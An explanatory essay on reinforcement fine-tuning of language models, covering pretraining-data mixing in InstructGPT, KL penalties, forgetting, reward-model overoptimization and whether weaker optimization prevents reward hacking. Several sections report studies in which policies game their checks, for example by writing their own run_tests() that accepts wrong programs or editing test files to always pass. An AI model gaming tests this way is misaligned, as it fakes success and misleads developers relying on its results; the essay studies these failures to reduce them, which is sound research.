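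Training time gives the most direct evidence about the strength of optimization. In Shen's experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, GRPO took 57 GPU-hours to reach its best test score. It reached the same score in 49 hours with the plain bonus and in 35 with the clamped, adaptive version. On the reasoning model, the corresponding times were 237, 215 and 186 hours. A moderate bonus can therefore speed up a run, probably because varied rollouts are more likely to include successes that the policy can learn from. The same variety could also help the policy find a rare shortcut.

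## What does mixing in pretraining data hold in place?

Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement fine-tuning preserves the model's predictions of ordinary text, which also preserves much of its general ability. It does little to constrain the policy's behavior on the training prompts, so the policy can still learn shortcuts that earn reward on them.

### The InstructGPT objective

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3, its main language model at the time, into InstructGPT. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximizes

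average of [r(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y))] + γ × average of log p(t)

The first average is over responses y that the policy writes to customers' prompts. The reward r comes from a model trained on human rankings, and the term with β is a KL penalty relative to q, the supervised model from which reinforcement learning started. The second average is over texts t from GPT-3's pretraining data. Raising log p(t) is ordinary next-token training, so this part of the objective continues pretraining while the policy also trains on the reward.

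The appendix gives β as 0.02 and γ as 27.8. The run used 256,000 rollouts and eight times as many pretraining examples, about 2 million. For each update, the software computed one gradient from 64 rollouts and another from pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ and added the two. This doubled the training time. With only four pretraining examples per rollout, the model's predictions of pretraining text often got worse during training.

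The pretraining term is closely related to a KL penalty. If d is the distribution of pretraining texts and p(t) is the policy's probability of text t, the average of log p(t) over d equals −KL(d ‖ p) minus the entropy of d. Training can't change that entropy, so maximizing the term minimizes KL(d ‖ p). The usual penalty averages over the policy's responses to training prompts, while this one averages over a fixed collection of text.

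### What it fixed and what it left alone

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) uses "alignment tax" to mean the performance a model loses on other tasks when a company trains it only on what its customers ask for. The concern was that developers would be less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at useful tasks.

The table shows the tax for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples. Higher scores are better.

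| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Longer training also weakened the protection. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of the run for their smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

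Labelers' preferences between responses hardly changed when the researchers added pretraining data. Labelers' ratings also depended little on the exact value of γ, although the reward model's score fell as γ increased.

The pretraining data also seems to have preserved some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest model gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 52% after PPO and 29% after PPO-ptx. For the largest model, the figures were 25%, 75% and 69%. PPO-ptx probably scored lower than PPO because web text contains many of these misconceptions, and training on it makes the models more likely to repeat them.

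"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that mixing in pretraining data worked better than simply increasing the KL coefficient. In the appendix's experiment on the smallest model, setting γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, to 20 or more reversed the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Without pretraining data, no KL coefficient did so, even at 2.0, which is 100 times the default, and the reward fell significantly. The reference model in this test was the original GPT-3, so the KL penalty pulled toward a model that did well on both benchmarks. The penalty probably failed because it compared the two models only on customers' prompts, which rarely resemble reading tests.

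The KL penalty was still necessary. With pretraining data mixed in but the KL coefficient β set to zero, labelers rated the responses poorly. The pretraining data therefore did not keep the policy from over-optimizing the reward on its training prompts.

### A second gradient

Let g be the gradient of the reward part of the objective and h the gradient of the average log-probability of ordinary text. With plain SGD, an update moves the weights by η × (g + γ × h), where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the log-probability of the text changes by

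η × (g · h + γ × |h|²)

The product g · h is negative if raising the reward makes ordinary text less likely. The second term is never negative, so it offsets some or all of the damage. If the model already predicts the text as well as it can, h is zero and mixing in the text does not hold the policy back. It starts to do so as the policy drifts and predicts the text less well.

The same update changes the reward by η × (|g|² + γ × g · h). If learning a behavior has no effect on ordinary text, g · h is zero and the pretraining data doesn't slow the learning.

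The coding shortcut comes close to this case. Suppose one pretraining document in a million contains a request like the training prompts, followed by an honest program. If the policy's use of the shortcut rises from 1% to 99%, the log-probability of an honest program falls by 4.6. Averaged over all documents and multiplied by a γ of 27.8, this drop lowers the objective by about 0.0001 points, while the policy gains 0.98 points of reward. A KL penalty with β = 0.02 would subtract 0.09 points for the same change, which is about 700 times as much but still too little to stop the shortcut.

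This calculation assumes that the policy can change its behavior on coding requests without changing anything else. In a real network, the same weights affect many behaviors, so learning the shortcut could make unrelated text less likely. The pretraining gradient would then oppose the shortcut, but only because of these side effects, and training could avoid that opposition by finding a version of the shortcut with fewer of them.

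Mixing in pretraining data made InstructGPT's training more stable. For the two smaller models, all PPO runs without it diverged at learning rates above about 8×10⁻⁶, while runs with it were less sensitive to the learning rate.

### Choosing the weight

The effect of γ depends on the size of γ × h relative to g, so a γ of 27.8 can't be interpreted on its own. The size of h depends on whether the software sums or averages the log-probabilities over a text's tokens, and the size of g depends on how the method turns rewards into advantages.

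As with an entropy bonus, halving every reward changes the balance between the reward and pretraining gradients only if the method doesn't divide by a standard deviation. In that case, it has the same effect as doubling γ. Adam can't correct for this, because the pretraining gradient doesn't shrink with the rewards.

Switching from Dr. GRPO to GRPO also changes the balance, because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. This makes them three times as large in a group of eight rollouts with one pass, and twice as large in an evenly split group. An engineer who makes the switch would therefore need to raise γ two- or threefold to keep roughly the same protection.

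The balance can also shift during a run. As the policy improves at its tasks, there are more groups in which every response earns the same reward. These groups contribute nothing to g, while the pretraining text contributes to every update. Adam partly compensates for the smaller total gradient, so late in a run the text may account for most of each step. A fixed γ doesn't prevent this, but monitoring the norms of the two gradients would reveal it.

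### Averaging the weights

A 2023 remedy for lost ability averages the model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, without changing the training objective. In experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the trade-off between reward and lost ability varied greatly across layers, so the method uses different averaging ratios for different layers.

For small changes to the weights, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the starting point, which may explain why averaging the fine-tuned weights with the starting weights can work well. An equal mix halves the distance, so the policy keeps about half of its gain in reward but only a quarter of its divergence. Unlike mixing in pretraining data, averaging weakens everything the policy has learned, including any shortcut.

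### How much does reinforcement learning forget?

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning does much less damage to other abilities than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty or pretraining data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty or supervised training on the same prompts. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new skill and keeping other abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised training, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

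*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each cell, the first number is the change in accuracy on the training task and the second is the average change on other tasks, both in percentage points. REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method that uses the rewards without computing advantages.

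| Training task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

They attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses that the current policy generates. Training with REINFORCE also caused little forgetting, so normalized advantages are not the cause. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when the model regenerated the correct answers at the start of each epoch, but answers generated only once, before training, did not prevent forgetting as well.

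The learning rate accounts for part of the damage. The default for supervised training on the model's own answers was 1×10⁻⁴, at least ten times the rates common in reinforcement fine-tuning. At 1×10⁻⁵, the models forgot less but learned the new task less well, even with more epochs.

On-policy training can stay close to the original model because it lets the policy keep its own correct answers. If the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a policy that is always correct must diverge from it by at least log 5, or 1.6 nats. The policy reaches this minimum by keeping the correct answers in their original proportions. Supervised training toward a single reference answer that the original model would write once in a million attempts requires a divergence of about 14 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that policy gradient training with pass-or-fail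 rewards converges to the policy closest to the original model among those that always earn the reward. If a shortcut also passes, that policy keeps it alongside the legitimate answers.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that the KL divergence on the new task determines how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. They tested this on a small image network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

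The best predictor is the KL divergence averaged over the original model's responses, which is the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. In the image experiment the usual direction was almost as good, at 93%, which matters for the theory because the proof is about that direction.

Supervised training can also cause little forgetting if its targets are close to the original model's predictions. In the image experiment, supervised training on the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that how far the model moves from the original matters more than the type of training. But Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test it on the largest models.

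InstructGPT lost a lot of ability even though PPO also trains on the policy's own responses. The type of reward may explain this. The policy can keep its usual style under a pass-or-fail check, but a model of human preferences can reward changes in tone and length on every prompt. Such changes could lower scores on reading tests that expect answers of a few words.

More recent agents also forget, though less. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained models to predict how their environment would respond to their actions. On a general knowledge test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 77.3% to 74.9% with reinforcement learning and to 67.2% with supervised training. The newer Qwen3-8B lost less than a percentage point with either method.

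In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents' success in domains outside the training set declined throughout reinforcement learning. Supervised training beforehand greatly reduced the decline in the domains it covered but made other domains more vulnerable. Added data may therefore protect mainly the abilities it exercises, which is a reason to draw it from a broad source such as pretraining text.

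### Auxiliary losses in current recipes

Some recent recipes still add a loss of this kind. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on Moonshot AI's model with about a trillion parameters, describes a "PTX loss" on hand-selected, high-quality examples during reinforcement learning. It is meant to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. According to the report, it substantially improves generalization across domains. Kimi K2's advantages are computed by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by a standard deviation, so scaling down the rewards would give the PTX loss more relative weight.

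Training on hand-selected answers can affect a policy differently from training on broad pretraining text. The gradient of log p with respect to a token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.99 as p falls from 90% to 1%. *TMS* (2026) argues that these larger gradients are how supervised training on fixed answers causes forgetting. If the policy develops a different but equally good way to answer, it gives the reference wording a low probability, and the resulting large gradients toward that wording can disturb unrelated abilities.

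*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that the match between the model and the source of its training examples matters. Training on answers from a larger Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model. The smaller Qwen3 model also scored higher on a set of difficult science questions than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies a supervised loss and reinforcement learning at the same time to teach mathematics. This combination preserved general abilities as well as reinforcement learning alone did, while every other recipe with supervised training lost 5 to 8 percentage points. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning keeping the model close to its original distribution. In InstructGPT, by contrast, the added pretraining text protected the model from the effects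 of reinforcement learning.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on Kimi K2's successor, gives an objective with no PTX term. Reinforcement learning on image tasks still raised the model's scores on text benchmarks, from 84.7% to 86.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and from 84.3% to 86.4% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The main reinforcement learning stage then trained on text and images together, across knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Rewarding the model on such a broad set of prompts trains many of the abilities that a PTX term would otherwise have to protect.

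## Does weaker optimization prevent reward hacking or postpone it?

Weaker optimization usually postpones reward hacking. A lower learning rate slows the learning of both the shortcut and the task, so a run that continues long enough still tends to learn the shortcut. Hacking can be prevented if training stops in time, if a penalty keeps the policy from reaching the shortcut, or if the policy learns to earn the full reward by doing the task as intended before it finds the shortcut.

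### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model's score can be optimized before the true reward starts to fall. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They then optimized the proxy score with PPO or best-of-n sampling, usually with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and tracked the gold score.

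The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and with positive constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and then shows that the formula holds up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

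The curves peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. At four times the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning keeps 61%. But reinforcement learning also needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so its slower decline doesn't make it safer. When plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods' gold scores looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

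Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, and the second formula also describes how the gold score changes over time. If halving the learning rate halves the distance covered per step, the fitted curve predicts that the policy will reach the same peak after twice as many steps and then decline half as fast. In that case, the lower learning rate would only postpone reward hacking.

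A KL penalty didn't improve the curve either. When the policy had moved a given distance, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the score level off earlier, which Gao and colleagues compare to early stopping. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

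Weaker optimization helps with only some kinds of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then this fraction of the gain in proxy score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so more optimization always helps, and the gold score can fall only for another reason. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

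In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization. Larger policies didn't overoptimize sooner, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. The paper cautions against extrapolating its curves of gold score against KL divergence to systems capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

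The same rise and fall in performance appears in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize posts. Models trained with a weak KL constraint performed best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. However, the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under one of the three training objectives.

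### How much optimization the data can support

A revision of these scaling laws from September 2026 relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a proxy trained on M comparisons and a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point. If the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain in true reward is at most

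σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both limits follow from the fact that the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is about σ × √(2 log n) above average. Selecting that draw requires a KL divergence of about log n, which gives the limit in terms of K. The limit in terms of M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about other responses, so the policy can't do better than choose the best of those 2pM.

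With p at 1%, 600 comparisons support about 2.6 nats of useful optimization and 300,000 support about 8.7. Collecting ten times as much data adds only about 2.3 nats. Once optimization exceeds the amount the data supports, the bound stops rising. The bound doesn't imply that the true reward falls, but further optimization can add only errors.

To test how the best achievable gold score depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in that score, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiments show clearly that returns to data are roughly logarithmic. The results for the smallest proxy barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, but tests on the larger proxies favored √(log M).

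They optimized the proxies with best-of-n sampling and by reweighting existing responses, without training a policy. The result can help in choosing a KL budget, but it doesn't show whether a policy that reaches the budget slowly ends up better than one that reaches it quickly.

### When hacking takes over a coding run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied how the training setup affects the timing of reward hacking. They recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function called run_tests() without showing it, and the policy could earn the full reward by writing its own version that accepted a wrong program. In the other runs, a program could earn the full reward by passing only the examples in the prompt, for instance by returning their expected answers.

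The onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. A higher initial rate of hacking did not always mean an earlier onset. Even with the same starting policy, the onset depended heavily on the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt and the order of the prompts.

The default learning rate was 7×10⁻⁵, with LoRA, but ten runs of the larger model used 3×10⁻⁵. For these ten, the paper reports exactly zero error when predicting the onset of hacking in some runs from the others. It records the final step as the onset for runs that never reach it, so hacking almost certainly did not take over in any of the ten. At the default rate, the onset varied between runs.

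The lower learning rate could still have only postponed reward hacking. Runs of the larger model lasted 193 steps on average, and the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. If the rate falls to about zero by the end, a whole run at 3×10⁻⁵ has the same summed learning rate as roughly the first quarter of a run at 7×10⁻⁵. Any hack that takes more than that first quarter to become dominant at the default rate would be absent at the lower rate, even if the lower rate only slowed learning.

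Raising the number of rollouts per prompt from the default of 16 to 32 or 64 could make reward hacking start earlier, because the policy has more chances to find a rare hack. Each update in these runs used 16 prompts. If the hack appears in 0.1% of rollouts, an update has a 23% chance of containing at least one example with 16 rollouts per prompt, and a 64% chance with 64 rollouts per prompt.

Reward hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other prompt orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems until late in training, when few correct programs compete with the hacks. They also designed new orders and picked four promising ones using a simulator fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. In real training with these four, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders. Accuracy before hacking began,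 counting only correct programs without hacks, was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

Changing the order of the prompts nearly doubled the time before reward hacking took over, without weakening the optimization or reducing accuracy. A lower learning rate slows learning of both the task and the hack, while a better prompt order lets the policy learn more of the task before the hack spreads. Hacking still took over eventually, so the benefit depends on stopping training before then.

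### When honest answers and hacks earn the same reward

A pass-or-fail test often gives an honest answer and a hack the same reward of 1. Under a KL penalty with raw rewards, the best policy then multiplies the probability of both by exp(1/β) before normalization, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model, no matter how strong the optimization is.

In the table, the reference model solves an easy problem honestly 20% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time. It takes the shortcut 1% of the time on both.

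| 1/β | Easy: honest | Easy: shortcut | Hard: honest | Hard: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 63% | 3% | 0.7% | 7% |
| 5 | 93% | 5% | 6% | 57% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% | 9% | 91% |

On the easy problem, strong optimization is fairly safe because honest answers have most of the available probability. On the hard problem, weaker optimization reduces hacking only because more answers fail, and hacks outnumber honest answers ten to one at every strength. If the hack earns more than an honest answer, as it can with a reward model, a higher β reduces the ratio of hacks to honest answers.

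Real training can depart from this theory. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested the theory on a transformer that learned to multiply single digits. The model had 101,706 parameters, which made it small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. For each of 64 problems, the reward accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every problem in some runs and the same for all 64 in others.

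Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. The table shows how this share changed, in percentage points, after 400 steps with Adam.

| Learning rate | Accepted on one problem only | Accepted on all problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻³ | Fell in all ten runs | +3 on average, with large differences between runs |
| 3×10⁻³ | −10 on average | +60 on average |
| 1×10⁻² | Rose in all ten runs, with accuracy down to 27.5% | Not compared here |

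Training on one problem affects the others because they all update the same weights. Accepting a particular wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it on every problem, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to. If a hack works on only one problem, training on all the others therefore discourages it. In an experiment that gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer no longer mattered.

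The lower learning rate seems to have done more than postpone the hack that used the wrong answer accepted on every problem. At both 1×10⁻³ and 3×10⁻³, the reward ended training within 0.001 of the best value. Almost no failures remained, so there was little gradient left to move the slower run toward the hack. The two rates therefore led to different policies with nearly the same reward, and more training would probably not have removed the difference.

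When hacks worked on only one problem, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.3 stopped training from suppressing them and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty preserved the reference model's mix of right and wrong answers. Weaker optimization can therefore lower accuracy and leave more hacking.

These results come from a very small model that the researchers had trained earlier to hack. The results show that the learning rate can change the outcome of training as well as its pace. They don't show how often this happens in large language models.

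### When the policy learns the hack first

The hardest case for weak optimization is a policy that has already learned to hack its reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) created this case by contaminating the training data in a way that could happen by accident. In its task, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy can edit both its answer file and the file that tests the answer, so it can earn the reward by making the test always pass.

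They first trained eight models directly with GRPO. Six never learned to hack and got better at the task, although the loophole was open throughout. They then trained the models that had not learned to hack on about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. After this supervised training, the models still almost never hacked, but several began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion ended with hacking rates above 96%, while another with 8 billion stayed near zero.

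The original models may not have learned the hack because they rarely or never sampled it. A small amount of earlier exposure removes that protection and can also shorten the delay that a low learning rate provides. If the hack's log-odds rise by 0.01 per update, as in the earlier example, a hack that starts at a probability of one in a million needs about 1,380 updates to reach 50%, while one that starts at 1% needs about 460.

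In a second experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples between 5%, 10% and 20% in a fixed set of 2,000. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share affected only how soon hacking spread, and all three versions ended near 80%. For a Qwen model of the same size, the final rate was about 19% with 5% cheating examples and 45 to 52% with 10% or 20%. The effect of earlier exposure to cheating therefore depended on the model.

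Hacking also displaced legitimate solutions. This fits a result that Li and colleagues describe for policies that treat each prompt separately. If two answers earn the same reward and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, plain gradient training changes the logarithm of their ratio at a rate proportional to

(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − pass rate)

When an honest answer and a reward hack can both pass, training increasingly favors whichever starts out more likely, until nearly every rollout passes. If that is the honest answer, the pressure toward the hack disappears as the pass rate approaches 100%. If the hack starts out more likely, training makes the honest answer rarer. Lowering the learning rate slows this process but doesn't change which answer is favored.

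### Limiting the direction of updates

Some researchers limit the direction in which training can move the weights instead of the distance. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. They first ran a few supervised steps on clean data and identified the main directions in which each weight matrix changed. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each gradient that lay along those directions.

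They compared this with plain reinforcement learning and two methods that make training smoother. Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training toward weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table shows the true reward, measured without the loophole.

| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
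| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One clean direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five clean directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten clean directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Gradient regularization and SAM only postponed the collapse, while the policies restricted to clean directions kept nearly all of their gains. Plain reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward of about 0.9 within 50 steps, but the policy restricted to one direction had not reached that level after 400 steps.

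The evidence for prevention is weaker for the runs with five or ten directions, which remained free of hacking until about step 200. Two epochs take about 190 updates with 2,048 rollouts per update and eight per prompt, so the last column may show these policies just before they began to hack.

Projecting a gradient also makes it smaller, although Adam would cancel much of that change. The comparison did not include training restricted to random directions, so it does not show whether the clean directions matter or whether any narrow restriction would work. The method also needs clean examples of the task. Still, the restricted policies in this experiment reached a true reward at least as high as the peak of plain reinforcement learning, so the protection did not reduce task performance.

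### Is every reward a maximal incentive?

One view is that the weak incentives employers use aren't available for AI. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that performance pay relies on a worker's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and quotes the claim that they "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly contrasts the people in economic models, who have desires of their own, with AI, whose misalignment comes entirely from the designer's inability to specify the right reward. A policy trained only on a reward has nothing to weigh that reward against, as a worker might weigh a small bonus against a free evening.

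This argument is correct about where training without a penalty ends up, because that end point doesn't depend on the size of the reward. With advantage normalization, a small reward doesn't slow the run either, which strengthens the argument.

A run can still end before it maximizes its reward. Gao and colleagues could stop at the peak of the gold score, and the coding runs at the lower learning rate ended before hacking became dominant. With raw rewards, a KL penalty also adds the opposing pressure that is otherwise missing, at least when the hack earns more than honest answers.

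A weak incentive may still cause some distortion. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's model of pay to AI systems. They prove that an agent neglects qualities its evaluation doesn't measure, whatever the training method. Their parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' actual goals, drives the agent's behavior.

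The proof shows that there is some distortion for every λ above zero, but not that it is large. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, the evaluation measures only one of them, and the level achieved in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation gives the measured quality its true weight, the agent divides its effort as follows.

| λ | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Loss of total value |
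|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

The model therefore supports the claim that imperfect evaluation always distorts behavior, but it also shows that the strength of the incentive matters a great deal. It doesn't connect λ to a learning rate or a number of updates, so an engineer can't use it to work out how to make the incentive weak.

The opposing view holds that step size and stopping time give optimization a finite strength. This describes actual runs better, but it can make hacking sound easier to avoid than it is. With a shorter run or a lower learning rate, the policy also learns less of the task. If the hack is more common than honest answers from the start, there may be no stopping point at which the policy has learned the task but not the hack.

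Stopping in time also requires a measure of the true reward, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked. In the experiment with clean directions, plain reinforcement learning reached a true reward of 0.505, compared with 0.541 for the best result, so an engineer who stopped training at that point would have lost little by using the simpler method. The proxy reward climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there while the true reward fell to zero, so an engineer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.
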